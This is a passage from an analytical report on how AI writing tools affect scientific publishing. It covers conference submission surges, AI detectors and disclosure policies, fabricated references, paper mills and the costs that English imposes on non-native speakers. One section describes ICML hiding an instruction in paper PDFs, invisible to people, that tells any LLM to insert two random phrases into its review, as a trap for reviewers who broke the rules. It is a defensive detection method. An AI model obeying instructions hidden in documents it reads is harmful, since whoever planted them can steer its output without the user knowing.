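| ICML, 2025 to 2026 | 12,107 | 24,661 | 104% | For about a day |
| ICLR, 2026 to 2027 | 19,525 | about 60,000 | about 207% | For nearly eight months |

### More researchers, or more papers from each?

Submissions to NeurIPS nearly tripled between 2017 and 2020, before any chatbot could write a paper, because machine learning had become popular. They grew more slowly in the three years after ChatGPT's release. Taken alone, the counts up to 2025 can therefore be explained without AI writing. The organisers of ICLR 2027 also say that much of the field's growth came before AI tools were good enough to play a substantive role in research.

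The latest figures are harder to explain that way. If ICLR had grown at the boom rate of 43%, it would have received about 28,000 papers for 2027. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors on arXiv posted about 36% more papers after they adopted LLMs. Applying that increase to every author brings the total to about 38,000, which is an overestimate because many authors already used LLMs in 2025. Even so, about 22,000 papers remain unexplained. Newcomers, repeat submissions and much better tools than those of 2023 could all have contributed.

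There is some evidence that newcomers contributed to the rise in submissions. About 20% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 had no author qualified to review, meaning that none of them had published at a major conference or journal in the field. About 40% of those papers had authors who submitted more than one such paper. The organisers say that such papers account for much of the recent rise at several conferences. ICLR accepted those that reached full review at about half the rate of papers with an author on the reviewing committee, though the organisers considered many of them excellent.

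*An analysis of AI-generated content* found that, at one workshop, single-author papers and papers by people who were first author on several read as more AI-generated than average. Someone working alone with a chatbot would fit this pattern, as would JBorrow's accounting student if the student had submitted to a machine-learning conference.

Some of the field's growth also comes from more people taking part. In-person attendance at ICML rose from about 8,000 in 2025 to more than 20,000 in 2026, and the meeting sold out for the first time. But ICML accepted about 27% of submissions in both years, so the number of accepted papers doubled along with submissions, and more accepted papers mean more authors attending. The move from Vancouver to Seoul may also have made the trip easier for researchers in Asia.

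Adding up submissions across conferences also counts some papers more than once. About 18,000 papers submitted to ICML 2026 were not accepted, and many of them probably went to NeurIPS or ICLR next. Each resubmission adds to reviewers' work, but the number of new papers is smaller than the sum of the three conferences' totals.

Prism may have helped with some of ICLR's 60,000 papers. However, machine-learning researchers are among the people least likely to need it, because most of them write code and could use a coding agent that also runs their experiments. Five months before the deadline, OpenAI had also decided to move Prism's team to Codex.

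### Preprint servers and journals

arXiv's public counter reveals less about a flood than it seems to. *Monthly Submissions* (2026) gives 2,980,812 submissions up to 12 March 2026. Adding the 2,431 articles that arXiv imported from elsewhere gives exactly the number of articles available on the site. The counter therefore covers only papers that arXiv posted, and a machine-written paper that a moderator turned away never appears in it.

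Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, told a researcher writing for Data & Society, a research institute, that his worries began with a graph showing a spike in rejections since 2023. He called LLMs "an existential threat to the entire enterprise". On that evidence, arXiv's problem began three years before Prism appeared.

Theoretical physics also seemed for a while to have a surge in papers, but the counts went by the date of each paper's latest version. The mathematician Peter Woit reported the counts in *Looks Like it is Happening…* after searching arXiv's high-energy theory section. He found 1,192 papers for December 2025, up from 780 a year earlier, and 1,137 for January, up from 659. In *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, Chang (2026) had Claude Code repeat the searches, got almost the same numbers, and noticed which date the searches used.

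That choice of date distorts the comparison. If physicists post a paper in December 2024 and revise it in March, it counts toward March instead of December. By February 2026, authors had had little time to revise papers from December 2025, so that month's count still included nearly all of its new papers, plus older ones revised that month. Recent months would look busier even if the number of new papers stayed constant. Woit's figures are poor evidence of a flood, and they would be no evidence against Prism anyway, because the apparent jump began in December 2025, before Prism launched.

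Submissions have grown less at journals than at the conferences. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that editors' decisions on submissions rose 43% between 2022 and 2025, while desk rejections rose 72%. If desk rejections made up 40% of decisions in 2022 (an invented figure), they would have made up 48% in 2025. Editors would have rejected many of the additional papers without review, but reviewers would still have received about 24% more papers.

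Larger journals grew more slowly than smaller ones, possibly because people with weak AI-written papers chose journals with few staff to screen them. The Scholarly Kitchen points out that honest researchers in growing fields looking for new places to publish could also explain the difference, and that the data can't separate the two explanations. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026), citing Forbes, reports a similar increase at one journal, where submissions had risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch and the writing had become worse.

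Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal and teaches medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, said in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen", so they sound better although "the underlying argument isn't quite there". Moody has the same worry about polish. At *Organization Science*, however, the AI-written text was worse than the human text. Perhaps the tools had improved by November 2026, or perhaps Wexler, like JBorrow, notices only the cases that don't fool her. She also found it disheartening that some of the authors were her colleagues. Requiring newcomers to prove themselves would not stop established academics from submitting such papers.

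### Reviews written by AI

At ICLR 2026, reviewers seem to have relied on chatbots more than authors did. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram, using a detector it sells, judged 21% of the reviews, or about 16,000, to be fully AI-generated. It found more than 50% AI content in only 9% of the papers.

Workload gives reviewers an obvious motive to use AI. ICLR 2026 needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people, a little over four each. At the same number of reviews per paper, 60,000 papers would need about 234,000 reviews. As in the congestion models, extra papers make the reviews worse, except that here a reviewer can have AI do the entire review.

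ICML let reviewers choose between two rules, one that banned LLMs and one that allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference looked for reviewers who broke these rules. For each paper, it drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to people, telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing a given pair is below one in ten billion, so a review that contained both had almost certainly come from a chatbot. A person then checked each flagged review.

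The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use an LLM. This count is a minimum, because the trap worked only when reviewers gave the PDF to a chatbot and copied its answer, and some models did not follow the instruction. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

ICML also desk-rejected 497 papers that the offenders had submitted, about 2% of all submissions. This was a punishment for bad reviewing, so these papers shouldn't be counted as AI-written. The rejections also affected co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

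*ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) cites a study that found that scores under the two rules differed by just 0.002 points. Either many reviewers ignored the ban, or the permitted uses didn't change their opinions. ICLR 2027 chose disclosure for reviewers as well. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit a review to submit their own original assessment too, and suggests that they skip the LLM and submit the original.

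### Disclosure at ICLR and Science

Moody praised ICLR's disclosure rule for 2026. *Policies on Large Language Model Usage at ICLR 2026* required authors to disclose any use of an LLM, both in the paper and on the submission form, and made them responsible for whatever the LLM produced.

To enforce the rule, ICLR (2025) ran AI detectors on the papers and passed suspicious ones to area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing. Because detectors make mistakes, ICLR acted only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. An author who hid their use of a chatbot but checked the output carefully was therefore unlikely to be penalized.

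Most of the enforcement focused on references. A program looked up every reference in bibliographic databases and on the web, but it raised many false alarms, such as flagging foreign-language papers whose titles had been translated into English. At least three people therefore checked each flagged submission, and authors could appeal. ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions in all, or 4%, and says invented references partly explain the high number, but it doesn't give a separate figure for them.

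The 2027 rule is more detailed. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section on AI use in every paper. Authors must disclose AI help with hypotheses, proofs, methods, the interpretation of results and translation. Oddly, the policy only recommends disclosing help with drafting parts of the paper, editing it, finding literature and formatting references.

Nearly everything Prism offered at launch is on the second list. An American who has a chatbot draft her introduction doesn't have to declare it, while a Korean who writes her own introduction and has a chatbot translate it must declare that where her reviewers can read it. If reviewers mark down papers that admit to AI help, the rule will put her at a disadvantage for being honest.

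*Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023, then allowed it that November if authors disclosed it. It told authors to declare AI help in the cover letter and acknowledgements, and to give the tool, its version and the full prompt in the methods section. That is more than ICLR asks. But if a paper has no such statement, an editor has little way to tell whether it needed one.

### A ban enforced by a detector

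NeurIPS went further in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. It allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The organisers argue that AI-written text shifts the work of checking from the author to the reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026).

The organisers used Pangram's detector, which normally cuts a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and estimates the chance that each contains AI text. It flagged every passage in 28% of the papers. Since a few AI sentences might be enough to flag a long passage, the organisers ran the detector again on passages of about 100 words, and the share of papers with every passage flagged fell to 2%.

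Based on the shorter passages, NeurIPS desk-rejected 178 of 969 papers. The rejected papers had at least 90% of their passages flagged, at least 80% flagged and an author with another suspicious submission, or at least 50% flagged and no admission of AI use. NeurIPS gave authors on another 123 papers, with between 80% and 90% flagged, until 15 June to prove that they had followed the rule.

Pangram reportedly flags less than 0.1% of human writing as AI-generated, which would mean about one paper in 969. It is harder to judge authors who had all the ideas themselves, let a chatbot heavily rewrite the text and then checked every line. NeurIPS admits that these authors are "often indistinguishable" from careless ones. To clear themselves, they needed an online version history that showed the paper before and after the AI's edits. Innocent authors who had drafted their papers offline might not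 have one.

In the organisers' tests on ten passages, the detector flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones. But ten passages is a very small sample, and with the shorter windows, three of ten papers written by ChatGPT scored below 90%.

The exercise also produced the best before-and-after comparison of AI text in submissions. Based on the longer passages, the share of papers in the datasets and evaluations track with at least half of their passages flagged rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. Prism launched in between, but ordinary chatbots also improved a lot, and the detector can't identify which tool an author used.

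The conferences do accept some kinds of AI help. For a week in September 2026, ICLR offered authors free comments from a Google system that looks for errors, weak experiments and unclear English. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that when ICML offered the tool, 35% of survey respondents with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. A tool like this could reduce the number of bad papers that reviewers see, but it would also help people hide the faults in weak papers.

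### Quotas

ICLR 2027 also limited each author to 20 papers, of which at most one could have no author qualified to review. If anyone was still over either limit at the deadline, ICLR would desk-reject their excess papers at random. Anyone on three or more papers had to review at least six.

These limits are easy to enforce because every author needs a profile on the submission site, so ICLR can count each author's papers. The 20-paper limit has little effect, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The organisers find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they kept the limit high to protect junior researchers whose supervisors add themselves to many papers.

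The one-paper limit is stricter, and it can restrict people it wasn't meant for. A researcher with thirty years of publications in biology counts as a newcomer. So does a doctoral student with several good papers that earlier conferences turned down after poor reviews. ICLR acknowledges both cases and the risk that newcomers will get around the limit by offering authorship to a qualified researcher who did no work on the paper.

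ICLR received about 60,000 papers despite the quotas. It's unclear from Hiemstra's post whether that count includes the papers ICLR removed for exceeding them, and the number might have been higher without the limits. But a quota on each author can't prevent an increase that comes from more authors. For example, 20,000 new authors could each submit one paper without breaking the rules.

For 2026, ICML asked authors with several papers to rank them, and told area chairs when the reviewers' scores disagreed sharply with the ranking. Like Lawford's quota, this relies on authors often knowing which of their papers is best, but it doesn't turn anyone away.

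### arXiv's rules

arXiv's rules have to work on things that its moderators can see quickly. In October 2025 arXiv restricted two kinds of paper in computer science, review articles, which summarise other people's research, and position papers. A chatbot can write either without any experiment. Authors now have to show that a journal or conference has already accepted the paper after peer review, and without proof arXiv will probably reject it, as The Decoder reported.

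Moderators can check a letter of acceptance in seconds. But the rule moves the work of judging these papers to peer reviewers, who were already short of time. It also delays honest authors by months, and a survey of a fast-moving field can be out of date by the time it is posted.

New authors also need an endorsement from an established author in the field. In January 2026, arXiv stopped accepting a university email address as a substitute. The endorser doesn't referee the paper. The requirement will stop some people who submit machine-written theories of physics, but also capable researchers at small universities who don't know anyone to ask.

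The harshest penalty came in May 2026, when Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced one-year bans for authors who submit obviously AI-generated work, 404 Media reported. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check an LLM's output, according to CERN Courier (2026), such as references to papers that don't exist or leftover notes from the model, like an instruction to fill in the real numbers.

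That high standard protects careful authors, including those who use a chatbot to correct their English. Co-authors who trusted a colleague with the bibliography are most at risk of unfair treatment. Fraudsters are less likely to be caught, because a paper about an imaginary experiment can have a perfect reference list. An author who used Prism's literature search properly would have been less likely to leave the kind of evidence that arXiv penalizes authors for.

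## Fabricated references, formulaic papers and paper mills

Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, so researchers have counted fabricated references more thoroughly than any other fault in LLM-assisted papers. In the largest counts, fabricated references began rising steeply about a year and a half before Prism launched.

### The Lancet audit

On 7 May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. It covered 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 in PubMed Central's open-access collection. HealthDay (2026) reports that these papers contained 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed ID, which identifies a paper in the main index of biomedical research, and left out the other 23%.

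CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the review team identified fabricated references. Software looked up each reference's ID and compared the paper it belonged to with the paper named in the reference. Filters removed harmless mismatches, such as abbreviated titles. The software then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four had its title, and as an ordinary error if the title existed but the ID was wrong.

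The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports a rise from about 4 to about 57 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The average paper had about 39 references that the team could check, so the 2026 figure is roughly one fabricated reference in 6,900. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

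The team tested the method on 500 records and found that its precision was 91%, so about nine in every hundred references it flagged as fabricated probably weren't. That error is too small to explain a twelvefold rise. But Practical Neurology notes that the team didn't estimate how many fabricated references the method missed.

The audit probably missed many fabricated references. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed ID, so the audit could catch a fabricated reference only if a chatbot, an author or the publisher's software had attached another paper's ID to it. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) tried a cruder method, searching reference lists for works supposedly written by both a J. Doe and a J. Smith, and reported finding more than 300 suspicious articles.

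Topaz and his colleagues think LLMs are a likely cause, but say that paper mills may have become more active or that the archive may have changed which journals it indexes. They found some signs of mills. The same two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects from gene-editing diagnostics to gut bacteria. However, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that many were probably honest mistakes by authors who hadn't checked a chatbot's output. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* also suggests that people rarely make up references without a chatbot's help.

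Prism had been out for three weeks when the audit ended. Since biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, Prism could have produced almost none of these references.

### A much larger count

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They searched for each title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search because the work is obscure or the software misreads the title. The team therefore used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the increase since then. This method estimates how many references are fabricated but doesn't identify which ones.

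| Archive | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month | Rise in papers with up to a tenth of references untraceable | Rise in papers with at least half untraceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points | 0.1 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

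Zhao and colleagues' estimate of fabricated references in PubMed Central for a single month is twice the number the Lancet audit found in more than three years. Most of the gap probably comes from references without an ID, which the Lancet team did not check. Zhao and colleagues may also have counted some real references as fabricated. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopt LLMs cite more books and newer work, which may be harder to trace.

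The last two columns show that the typical affected paper has a few bad references among many good ones. The last column grew noticeably only on SSRN. It should have grown more if most of the rise came from papers that a chatbot invented from start to finish. This pattern looks more like carelessness than organised fraud, although a paper mill with a good chatbot could also produce a paper with only one false reference.

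Inexperienced authors were more likely to cite papers that don't exist. On arXiv, last authors on papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers. People working alone or in small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references. JBorrow's accounting student would fit this description, but so would a doctoral student with an absent supervisor.

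Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints through to journal publication and found that 85% of the untraceable references were still there after peer review.

Both studies found that the rise steepened in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The Lancet team attributes the lag to the time papers take to be published, but even a 200-day delay would put the rise in mid-2023. Preprints, which appear within days, show the same late rise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chatbots had by then started to search the web and insert citations by themselves, as Prism later did inside the manuscript.

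Prism could have given authors more reliable references than an old chatbot and still increased the total number of fabricated ones, if authors relied on it for more of their references. In a hypothetical case, an early chatbot supplies 1% of all references and fabricates 30% of those, so 0.3% of the total are fabricated. If a later tool fabricates only 2% of the references it supplies but supplies 20% of the total, the fabricated share rises to 0.4%. The five correct references in the Hong Kong librarian's trial can't show whether any increase in use outweighed any gain in reliability, and Zhao and colleagues' data end five months before Prism's launch.

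### Fabricated references at conferences

The count that got the most attention in machine learning came from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detectors. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report that the company checked 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 with its Hallucination Check tool. The tool flagged 90 papers, and people confirmed at least one fabricated reference in 50 of those 90.

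GPTZero benefits if the problem looks large. It uses its post to invite readers to try its tool, and Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR hired the company to check later submissions. But the post lists a fabricated reference from each of the 50 papers, so anyone can check them. One lists its authors as "K. Arnold, J. Smith, and A. Doe", and another gives example.com as its web address.

The rate is harder to trust than the examples. Fifty papers out of 300 is 17%, which would mean more than 3,000 across the conference, but GPTZero expected to find only hundreds. It also doesn't explain how it chose the 300. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reports a far lower rate from a scan of all 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025.

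GPTZero stresses that three to five reviewers had read each ICLR paper and mostly missed the fabricated references. More reassuringly, the reviewers disliked most of the papers anyway. Of the 50 papers in GPTZero's list, only four averaged 6 out of 10 or better, and 35 averaged below 4. The two that averaged 8 are more worrying for ICLR, though one false reference doesn't prove that their research was bad.

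University researchers who don't sell a detector found the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three language-technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one fabricated reference, and half of those came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent meeting. Nature (2026) describes what is probably the same study and reports that the share of affected papers rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

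ACL 2026 then found citations to nonexistent papers in the final versions of more than 100 accepted papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). This is one of the few counts recent enough to include papers finished in Prism, and language-technology researchers commonly use LaTeX. But it isn't possible to tell from a false reference which program produced it, and none of these studies recorded what software the authors used.

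### Why publishers don't just check every reference

Topaz and his colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review. Badalova and Mayr tested five free programs that do this on 104 references, 33 of which they knew to be faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. At that rate, an editor checking a paper with 40 good references would have to look up about 20 of them by hand. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references, but it missed 15 faulty ones.

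*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, started with 464 suspicious references, but hand-checking confirmed only 30 as fabricated. The number at the field's main conference rose sharply, from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, but is still very small.

Publishers were only beginning to respond in 2026. At the time of the Lancet audit, they had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends papers with doubtful references back to their authors and usually rejects papers that have more than a few. The open-access publisher PLOS was still "exploring options" for checking all its submissions.

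Editors also disagree about when a fabricated reference should lead to retraction. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, wrote in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper containing one. Topaz would correct most such papers and retract only those whose conclusions depend on the false references. His approach is fairer to an author whose chatbot garbled one background citation, but it requires an editor to judge every case.

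Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that references to real papers can cause a bigger problem than fabricated ones when an AI picks ones that are inaccurate or biased. ai_critic made a similar complaint about decorating a bibliography.

### Real data, worthless papers

A paper can have real data and real references and still be useless. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) provides free online data from examinations and interviews of thousands of Americans. An author can choose one factor, such as a vitamin level, and one condition, such as depression, run a standard statistical test, and report a link between them. The same author can repeat the process the next month with a different vitamin to produce another paper.

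*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers of this kind from the previous decade. An average of four a year came out between 2014 and 2021, but 190 came out between January and 9 October 2024. Many used only some of the survey's years or participants without explaining why, which lets authors try different subsets until one gives a result.

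The formula produces false results even if nobody cheats. Suppose researchers test 100 factors against 50 conditions, and none of the factors is related to any of the conditions. At the usual 5% threshold, about 250 of the 5,000 tests will still appear to show a link. Each can become a paper, with a plausible explanation from a chatbot. Statistical corrections for this problem don't work if every author reports a single test and nobody counts the rest.

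GRADE Working Group's *AI-Assisted Paper Mills Are Flooding Health Research Databases* (2026) summarises a follow-up by Matt Spick and colleagues. Spick also worked on the NHANES study. The team used trends from before 2023 to forecast how many papers each of 36 health datasets would produce, then compared the forecasts with the actual numbers up to 2025. Nine datasets, including NHANES and UK Biobank, had so many more papers than forecast that the team considered them likely targets of exploitation.

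If easier writing were enough to cause a flood, papers should have surged for all 36 datasets, not just nine, since a chatbot can write about any of them equally well. The nine probably had something else in common, such as data that are easy to analyse or a template that authors could copy. A surge after 2022 also doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote the papers, because paper mills and ordinary academics can both follow a template without one.

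At launch, Prism could have helped only with writing an NHANES paper. After the March 2026 update, it could also run the analysis and draw the graphs, so one person could do the whole job in one window. But the number of these papers was already rising steeply in 2024, and most medical authors don't use LaTeX.

### How a paper mill works

To get a manuscript, a paper mill may pay a ghostwriter, or take an old paper and swap one gene or disease for another. It often reuses images. It then sells places on the author list to buyers who may never meet. Finally, to get the paper published, it either submits it to a journal normally or uses a broker who has influence over editors.

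In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) linked 2,213 papers that shared images despite supposedly describing different experiments. Papers with the same images tended to appear at about the same time and from the same publishers, as they would if a mill produced them in batches. Journals had retracted only 34% of the 2,213 papers. More than 90% were published by 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

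Richardson and colleagues also looked at who had let such papers through at PLOS ONE, a very large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. They tested whether any editors had accepted later-retracted or publicly criticised papers more often than chance would explain, and looked for editors who sent an unusual number of their own papers to the editors this test flagged. They identified 45 people, or 0.25% of the journal's editors, who had handled 1.3% of its papers but 30% of its retracted ones. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. Some of them may just have been careless, but one group repeatedly handled each other's submissions.

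A broker called ARDA advertised a list of journals in which it could guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When a major index removed some of these journals for poor standards, ARDA dropped them and added others. One of the listed journals, on HIV care, published a paper about roasting hazelnuts.

Richardson and colleagues collected 32,786 suspected mill papers and found that their number had been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted papers and every 15 years for all scientific papers. The mill and retraction figures include only papers that somebody caught, so part of the growth may reflect more people looking. The team acknowledges this and also says that most mill papers remain undetected.

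Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of fake papers either. *How to fight fake papers*, a review of earlier estimates, reports that two journals put mill submissions at 5 to 10%, while others had rates of up to 46%. Journals had retracted only about 0.01% of papers from 2019 because they came from a mill.

### What cheaper writing saves a mill

A writing tool makes the writing cheaper for a paper mill. In an invented example, a mill sells four author places on a paper for $1,000 each. It pays a ghostwriter $400, a broker $1,000 and the journal's publication fee of $1,500, leaving $1,100. If a chatbot writes the paper for free, the mill can keep the extra $400 or cut each customer's price by 10%. A lower price would attract some buyers, but the mill would still need a journal to accept the paper.

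*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) predicts a much bigger change, arguing that AI agents could replace a mill's writers and data workers, reduce costs by orders of magnitude and produce in one day what a human mill produces in a year. The paper does not measure this, and its argument is more convincing about production than about sales. A mill producing a thousand papers a day would soon run out of compliant editors and customers, though it could still overwhelm reviewers by submitting every paper.

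Cheap AI writing may matter more to people who used to buy from mills. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, having someone else write one, or writing one for someone else. A resident who needs one publication for a promotion can now have a chatbot write an NHANES paper instead of paying a mill to be listed as an author. The result may be just as worthless, but no broker or shared image connects it to other papers, so Richardson and colleagues' methods wouldn't find it.

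Paper mills were still selling authorship in 2026, however. Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (2026) reports that in August the computer scientist Richard Fateman received an unexpected email offering him co-authorship of articles intended for prestigious journals. The sender's company called itself Springer Journals Online but had no connection to the publisher Springer. If customers wanted only text, free chatbots should have put mills out of business years earlier. Customers presumably also pay for the promise of acceptance, which Prism couldn't offer.

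Glyn Moody's worry that polish hides the signs of fraud applies well to what investigators call tortured phrases, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. Paper mills used to produce these by running copied text through software that replaced words with synonyms, to get past plagiarism checks. Richardson and colleagues searched for tortured phrases and found suspiciously many at 183 conferences run by IEEE, the engineering association. An LLM can reword a stolen paragraph without such mistakes, so a count of tortured phrases could fall even while fraud increased.

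The IEEE conferences also weaken the argument that mills have no use for a LaTeX editor. Much of the trade is in biomedicine, but some is in engineering and computing, where many authors use LaTeX. A mill in those fields could have used Prism, but it would have gained little over an ordinary chatbot because it was already paying people who knew how to format a paper. It also might not have wanted to keep all its manuscripts on OpenAI's servers.

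If prose and references no longer reveal that a paper is fake, journals can ask for its data. In the *PLOS Medicine* editorial *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, Lumbard and Routledge (2025) call for data sharing as a defence against paper mills. Data sharing makes fraud harder because someone who invents an experiment must also invent a convincing dataset, which other researchers can inspect for odd patterns. But a coding agent can generate data as easily as it can analyse them. The NHANES papers would also pass this check, since their data are genuine and already public. To stop such papers, editors have to ask why the authors chose that particular vitamin, disease and range of years.

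## Do writing tools help researchers who are not native English speakers?

Unlike a paper mill's customers, many honest researchers already have good results but struggle to write them up in English. The strongest argument Prism's defenders made was that it would help these researchers, and a lot of research is relevant to that claim.

### What English costs

*The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. All of them had published at least one paper in English as first author. The table gives the estimates for those who had published only one.

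| | Moderate English (Bolivia, Spain, Ukraine) | Low English (Bangladesh, Japan, Nepal) | English as an official language (Britain, Nigeria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper in English | 47% | 91% | – |
| Extra time to write a paper in English | 51% | 30% | – |
| Have had a paper rejected over its English | 38% | 36% | 14% |
| Often or always asked to improve the English | 43% | 43% | 3% |

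These researchers estimated that the same paper would take them less time in their first language than native speakers spend on a paper in English, so they weren't slow writers in general. More experienced researchers showed no gap in writing time, but Amano and colleagues suspect that many of those who found English hardest had already left research.

The rejection figures depend on authors' beliefs about why their papers were rejected, and it is less painful to blame poor English than poor science. Some other evidence supports the figures, though. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025) describes a study in which abstracts in native-like English got higher ratings for scientific quality than abstracts with the same content in less native-like English. But *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that, before chatbots, papers that were easier to read had only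 a weak advantage at ICLR. The bias against less native-like English is probably real, but its size is uncertain and may vary by field.

*Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey to compare the output of researchers with similar careers, incomes and fields. Its model implies that, by the middle of the sample's range of experience, scientists from the low-English countries had published about 33% fewer papers in English than native speakers. That gap disappeared when the count included papers in all languages. Some of the disadvantage therefore comes from employers who count only English papers, which universities could fix without any software. Women had published about a third fewer papers than men on either count, and writing tools are unlikely to change that.

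Authors could always pay someone to correct their English. In the New Zealand experiment described earlier, professional editors spent about six hours on each paper. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, that would be $300 per paper, and more if the author rewrote it for another journal. The Japanese scientists in Amano's survey often paid for editing, but those from Bangladesh and Nepal mostly had neither a paid editor nor a colleague who checked their English for free.

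Wallwork's *Do research AI rules disadvantage non-native English scientists?* gives the example of a former student from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has no accredited editing agency. Universities there can't afford AI subscriptions, and currency restrictions make it harder to pay for services abroad. A few journals help authors directly. Dentistry33's *Scientists who don’t speak fluent English get little help from journals* describes a scheme at *Evolution* that pairs authors with an editor who makes light corrections. But a scheme like this needs volunteers, whereas a free chatbot can correct any number of drafts within minutes.

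Writing is only part of the extra work, however. Amano and colleagues calculate that a doctoral student who is not a native speaker can need up to 19 extra working days a year to read in English. Non-native speakers also took 38% to 94% longer to prepare a talk. A chatbot can translate a paper or draft a script for a talk, but the speaker still has to answer questions from the audience.

### Who uses AI, and how their writing changes

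The people with the most to gain seem to use AI more. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,059,622 biomedical papers that journals accepted between 2021 and 2024. It used the word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues to estimate the share of sentences in each paper's introduction and discussion that came from AI.

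The estimate rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking countries. The starting figures are mostly false alarms, since they date from before ChatGPT, so the rises of 15.5 and 11.4 percentage points are more informative than the levels. After adjusting for journal, field and other differences, the rise was on average only 2 points larger in non-English-speaking countries, so English speakers were adopting the tools nearly as fast.

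Differences between individual countries were larger. The average AI share rose by 10.2 points in China and 3.5 points in the Netherlands, where people speak English very well. These figures are grouped by where authors work, so a Chinese postdoc in Boston is counted under an English-speaking country. That probably makes the gap between native and non-native English speakers look smaller than it is.

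AI use grew more among corresponding authors, who usually lead the project, if they had fewer publications, fewer citations or shorter careers. First authors usually write the draft, and among those in non-English-speaking countries, AI use grew about as much for established researchers as for others. If researchers used AI mainly to make up for inexperience, the established ones should have needed it less, so this pattern fits better with using AI to make up for weak English.

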